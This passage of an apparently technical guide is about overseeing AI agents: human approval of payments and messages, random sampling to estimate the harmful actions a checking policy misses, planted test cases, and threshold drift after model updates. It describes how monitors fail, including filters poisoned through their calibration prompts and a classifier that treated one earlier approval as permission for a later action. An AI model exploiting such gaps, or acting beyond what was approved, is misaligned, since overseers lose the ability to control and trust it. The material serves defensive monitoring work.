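| Make a payment | A person, who sees the amount and recipient | A sandbox can't show the real effect, and a mistake may be irreversible |
| Send a message to an outsider | A model checks for secrets, then a person reads the draft | Nobody can reliably recall a sent message, and the user is responsible for what it says |

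A second model can review a force push first, so that a person only has to decide the harder cases. If the user has asked the agent to rewrite the history of their own branch, the model can approve the push without asking the user. If the user said only to "clean up" the branch, the model should ask, even if the agent already had permission for a similar push. Anthropic found that its classifier sometimes treated one earlier approval as permission for a later action.

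Some companies already require a person to approve outgoing messages. A platform engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode so that it never approves emails or Slack messages. This makes sense because messages are usually a small share of an agent's actions, so users get few approval prompts and can read each one properly. When no one is available, the system can save the draft and let the agent continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply.

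## Measuring what the policy misses

A checking policy collects evidence only about the actions it checks. Suppose a filter sends 858 of a day's 10,000 actions to the sandbox, which blocks eight harmful ones. Unless somebody noticed the damage, the log would look the same whether the other 9,142 actions did no harm or deleted twenty databases. A catch rate based only on checked actions is therefore a poor guide to how well the whole policy works.

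Medical researchers call this verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds 50 cancers. Of the 400 people with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, which finds 5 cancers. Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if they are typical of everyone with the same scan result, about 67 people with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have cancer, so the scan caught only 57% of all cancers.

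More analysis of the same records doesn't help. In *Post-Audit Mirage*, Behera and Payal (2026) built 272 pairs of simulated deployments. In each pair, the same agent update is safe in one deployment and harmful in the other, but the records available beforehand are identical. All nine decision rules they tested made the same choice in both deployments. A rule that always decides must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two, and only new outcomes can tell them apart.

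### Estimating misses from a random sample

An operator can get fresh outcomes by running a random sample of the actions that the policy would leave unchecked:

1. Give every action some chance of selection, even those with the lowest scores. The chance can depend on the action's type and score.
2. When the agent submits an action, make the random draw and record the chance that applied.
3. Run the selected actions in the sandbox and establish whether each one is harmful.
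4. Count each harmful action as 1/π actions, where π was its chance of selection.
5. Add these numbers up to estimate how many harmful actions the policy would have missed.

Suppose the system samples one in three of the actions just below the threshold and one in fifteen of the harmless-looking package installations, and finds one harmful action in each group. Inverse-probability weighting then gives an estimate of 3 + 15, or 18 misses. A harmful installation enters the sample one time in fifteen and counts as 15 when it does, so on average it counts once. The operator sets the sampling chances and so knows them exactly, whereas medical researchers often have to estimate them afterwards from who was tested, as Arifin and Yusof (2025) do in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*.

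The sampled runs needn't delay the agent. If the system saves a snapshot before each selected action, it can test those actions overnight, although that is too late to prevent any harm they cause.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes two conditions under which such weighting fails. The first is that some items have no chance of selection. For example, if edits inside a project were exempt from sampling, the estimate would miss any harm they do. The second is that the audit makes systematic mistakes, which matters a lot when harm is rare. If the sandbox wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, a sample of 1,000 harmless actions produces about ten false alarms. Scaled up to 9,142 unchecked actions, that becomes about 91 apparent misses. A person should therefore confirm every flag.

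Lawyers use a similar method, called an elusion test, to find out what they missed when sorting large collections of documents. They review a random sample of the documents they set aside. ACEDS, an association for specialists in this work, describes the test in *There is no one size fits all sample size*. It warns that sampling only the documents set aside can overestimate the share of relevant documents found, and recommends sampling the reviewed ones too. An operator should likewise re-examine some actions that the sandbox ran and allowed, because in the example of 10,000 actions, the sandbox lets through about 1.5 of the harmful actions it runs, while the filter misses only 0.7.

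### How many actions to sample

If the true rate of harm is p, a sample of n actions contains no harm with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which is therefore the upper 95% limit on the rate after a sample with no harm. For 1,000 sampled actions, the limit is about 0.3%, or about 27 harmful actions among the 9,142. That is more than the ten assumed for the whole day. The 1,000 runs would also take about an hour, longer than the 858 checks the filter requests.

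The operator has to collect the sample over weeks. At 540 runs a day, the sample would reach 16,200 runs in a month. If none of them were harmful, the upper limit would be about 1.7 misses a day. If one were harmful and had a 5.9% chance of being selected, the operator would estimate 17 misses for the month, with a 95% interval of 1 to about 94.

Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in medicine. In their example, finding one missed cancer instead of two raises the estimated catch rate from 77% to 87%. They also cite a cervical cancer study that reported a corrected rate of 100% because it had found no missed cases. A single missed case would have reduced the rate to 70%. An operator should therefore report how many harmful actions the sample contained, as well as the weighted estimate. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), which estimates misses in groups ranging from 73 to 5,861 items,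 gives a separate interval for each group because a single interval would suggest too much precision.

Choosing the sampling rates well makes the estimate more precise. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) derives the best rates for a fixed number of human labels. Above a minimum rate, each group's chance of selection should be proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's estimated rate of the outcome. If harm is rare, a group with 100 times the risk should have about ten times the chance of selection. The gain was small in the paper's simulations, where sampling every group equally raised the variance by only about 8%. It should be larger where risks differ more.

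They also combine the sample with a model's predictions for every case. Applied to harm, the estimated total is

Σ mᵢ + Σ (yᵢ − mᵢ)/πᵢ

where mᵢ is the predicted probability that action i is harmful, yᵢ is 1 if the audit finds harm and 0 if it doesn't, and the second sum covers only the sampled actions. The sample corrects the predictions, so the estimate is right on average even if they are poor, provided that no action's own audit result helped to produce its prediction.

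Correcting a judge's verdicts with error rates measured once is less reliable than using random audits. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis in which three judging models recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of agent sessions but only 18% to 48% in the longest. On their own partly simulated benchmark, reusing one set of error rates made estimates of an agent's success rate wrong by up to 24.5 percentage points, compared with less than 0.3 points with random audits. Harm is far rarer than success, so an operator using the same number of audits to estimate the rate of harm would get a much larger error relative to that rate.

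Checking the results every day creates another problem, because an ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for only one check. In 200 simulated runs, the interval was recalculated after every case, up to 3,000 cases. It contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the runs. A confidence sequence, which is a wider interval designed for repeated checks, did so in 99.5%. An operator who plans to stop sampling once the results look good needs a confidence sequence.

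### Testing with planted cases

Real harm is too rare for testers to measure a miss rate quickly from real cases alone, so they also plant harmful actions whose correct verdict they know. A small set of cases gives only a rough estimate. On the 52 real cases that Anthropic collected for auto mode, the miss rate was 17%, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Narrowing that interval to about 5 points either way would take about 220 cases.

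Testers can easily reach such numbers by planting cases. The 5.7% miss rate on Anthropic's 1,000 synthetic cases has an interval of only about 4% to 7%. But that interval is entirely below the one for the real cases, and it applies only to the kinds of harm the testers thought to plant.

Planted actions have to pass through the whole policy, including the filter, because sending them straight to the sandbox measures only the sandbox. Each one should also have a harmless counterpart, as in the tests of CAPER, so that a stricter threshold isn't mistaken for better judgement. The testers should hide some cases from whoever tunes the threshold, and run all the cases in an environment where they can do no damage.

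### Comparing policies at equal cost

A selective policy needs to beat simpler ways of using the same budget. The table compares five policies on the day of 10,000 actions, with the same 3.7-second checks and sandbox error rates.

| Policy | Sandbox runs | Checking time | Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random choice | 858 | 53 minutes | 0.7 | 8.6 |
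| Every twelfth action | 833 | 51 minutes | 0.7 | 8.3 |
| Filter, then sandbox | 858 | 53 minutes | 4.6 to 7.9 | 8.5 |
| Every action | 10,000 | 10.3 hours | 8.4 | 100 |

The range for the filter depends on whether half of the harm is hidden from it. Only the middle three policies use similar amounts of time and compute. The other two show how much the policy gains over doing nothing and how much it loses by not checking everything. Fixed intervals should be tested separately because they can coincide with a pattern in the work, and in the coding experiment by Zou and colleagues they did no better than no checks. The time and compute counted for the selective policy should include scoring every action and the sampled runs that measure its misses.

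For each policy, the operator should report:

- harm prevented, as expected loss as well as a count, with an interval
- false blocks, per action and per task
- added delay, at the median and at the 95th or 99th percentile
- machine time and model fees
- the share of tasks completed

*LatentRiskBench* (2026), which measures risks that depend on the state of a company's systems, reports a median delay of 0.43 s per audited action and a 95th-percentile delay of 1.9 s. Its case study confirms flagged actions by replaying them in a sandbox. Replaying them removes false alarms from the results but provides no evidence about actions the audit didn't flag.

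The comparison should use whole task runs, because blocking an action changes what the agent does next, and it's impossible to tell from a recorded log whether the agent would have recovered. The analysis also has to account for similarities between tasks. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on ten tasks from each of 40 code repositories. Treating all 400 tasks as independent produced at least one false difference between systems 18.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% when the analysis grouped tasks by repository.

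### Spending trials where failures matter most

Operators also have to ration the tests they run before releasing a new version. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) studied how to choose these tests in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*. They used 70 airline customer-service scenarios and 824 recorded trials, with GPT-4o playing both the agent and the customer. Each scenario has a fixed impact score: 5 if it should involve an irreversible action, 4 for a change that needs payment or confirmation, 3 for other changes, and 1 for a request that only reads information.

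The method, based on Thompson sampling, keeps a probability distribution for each scenario's failure rate. It draws a random value from each distribution, multiplies it by the scenario's impact score and runs the scenario with the highest result. Each failure shifts that scenario's distribution upwards, and each success shifts it downwards. An untested scenario has a wide distribution, so its random value is sometimes high enough for it to be run. A second model predicts failure rates from features known in advance, such as whether the scenario involves a payment, which gives untested scenarios a better starting point.

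The researchers replayed the recorded trials in 30 random orders, using the same orders for every method. The table shows the impact-weighted failures each method found as a share of the maximum possible with that many trials.

| Method | 50 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal trials for every scenario | 24.9% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Impact × observed failure rate, with 10% random choices | 82.1% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
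| Thompson sampling with features | 86.1% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

At 50 trials, most of the gain comes from considering impact and past failures at all, which the simpler rule also does. Equal allocation used 34.2% of those trials on the 24 scenarios that never failed, while Thompson sampling used 2.8%.

Failures were also common, which gave the method plenty of results to learn from. Going by the paper's cost figures, about 43% of trials failed under equal allocation. If only one action in 1,000 were harmful, 50 trials would usually find no failures, and the choice of what to test would depend almost entirely on the impact scores and the features. The measure also counts repeated failures of the same scenario, so a high score doesn't mean the method found many different faults.

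The approach therefore suits planted cases, where failures are frequent enough to learn from and the budget after each update is small. It can't replace the random sample, because it concentrates on likely failures and so would overstate the failure rate. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also warn against treating a scenario as safe because it received few trials. An operator could use most of the test budget this way and reserve a fixed share for random selection.

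### Drift after an update

A threshold can stop working when a model changes, even if the filter still ranks actions well. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied filters that read a language model's internal states. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model without changing the filter. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and at least halved in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Yet the probability that a harmful prompt scores above a harmless one, a common measure of ranking, never changed by more than 0.0058.

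A change of that size would increase the number of flagged actions from about 100 in 10,000 to about 1,500, and the sandbox time from 6 minutes to more than 90. A drop in flagged actions is harder to notice, because the sandbox is less busy while more harm may be getting past the filter.

In all nine comparisons of their first phase, Shire and Kim restored the rate by scoring stored harmless prompts with the new model and choosing a new threshold. The operator has to protect those prompts, because when the researchers replaced 1% of them with selected harmful ones, the new threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. The operator also can't tell from harmless prompts whether detection has fallen. In one test, an attacker who controlled the update weakened detection of one category of harm, and only a set of labelled harmful prompts revealed the drop.

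*RADE* (2026) proposes testing each update on a fixed set of actions and measuring the share whose outcomes change. If 30 of 1,000 stored actions switch between "allow" and "run in the sandbox", a person can examine those 30. Providers may also change a service without notice. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one of them the next. The paper's suggested explanation is an unannounced change, but the model's ordinary variation could also explain a single failure. Running the fixed set every day would help distinguish between the two.

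Drift can also come from the work itself. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) point out that a classifier's block rate doesn't rise when new kinds of harm appear that it wrongly allows. Their monitor estimates errors separately among allowed and blocked items. It detected all ten simulated attack campaigns, but typically only once attacks made up 11.5% of the traffic, so it might never detect harm that occurs in one action in 1,000.

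Drift alarms need calibrating too. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes an alarm that was meant to go off 5% of the time when the agent hadn't changed. It went off about 90% of the time instead, because its designers set the threshold using larger samples than the monitor later used.

Several signs suggest that a threshold needs resetting:

| Sign | Possible cause | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
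| The flagged share doubles or halves while the work stays the same | An update shifted the scores | Rescore stored harmless actions and set a new threshold |
| The random sample finds more harm below the threshold | New kinds of harm, or a weaker filter | Lower the threshold, or always run that type of action |
| The policy misses more planted cases | Detection has fallen | Find the stage that misses them; a new threshold may not be enough |
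| Fewer flagged actions prove harmful | Harm is rarer, or the filter is less selective | Compare with the planted cases before raising the threshold |
| Checks use up the budget early | More actions, longer runs or shifted scores | Recalculate the value of a second of checking |

A new tool has no past results to base a threshold on. The operator can run all of its actions in the sandbox at first, then reduce the share as harmless results accumulate. After 300 actions with no harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on the tool's rate of harmful actions is still about 1%.
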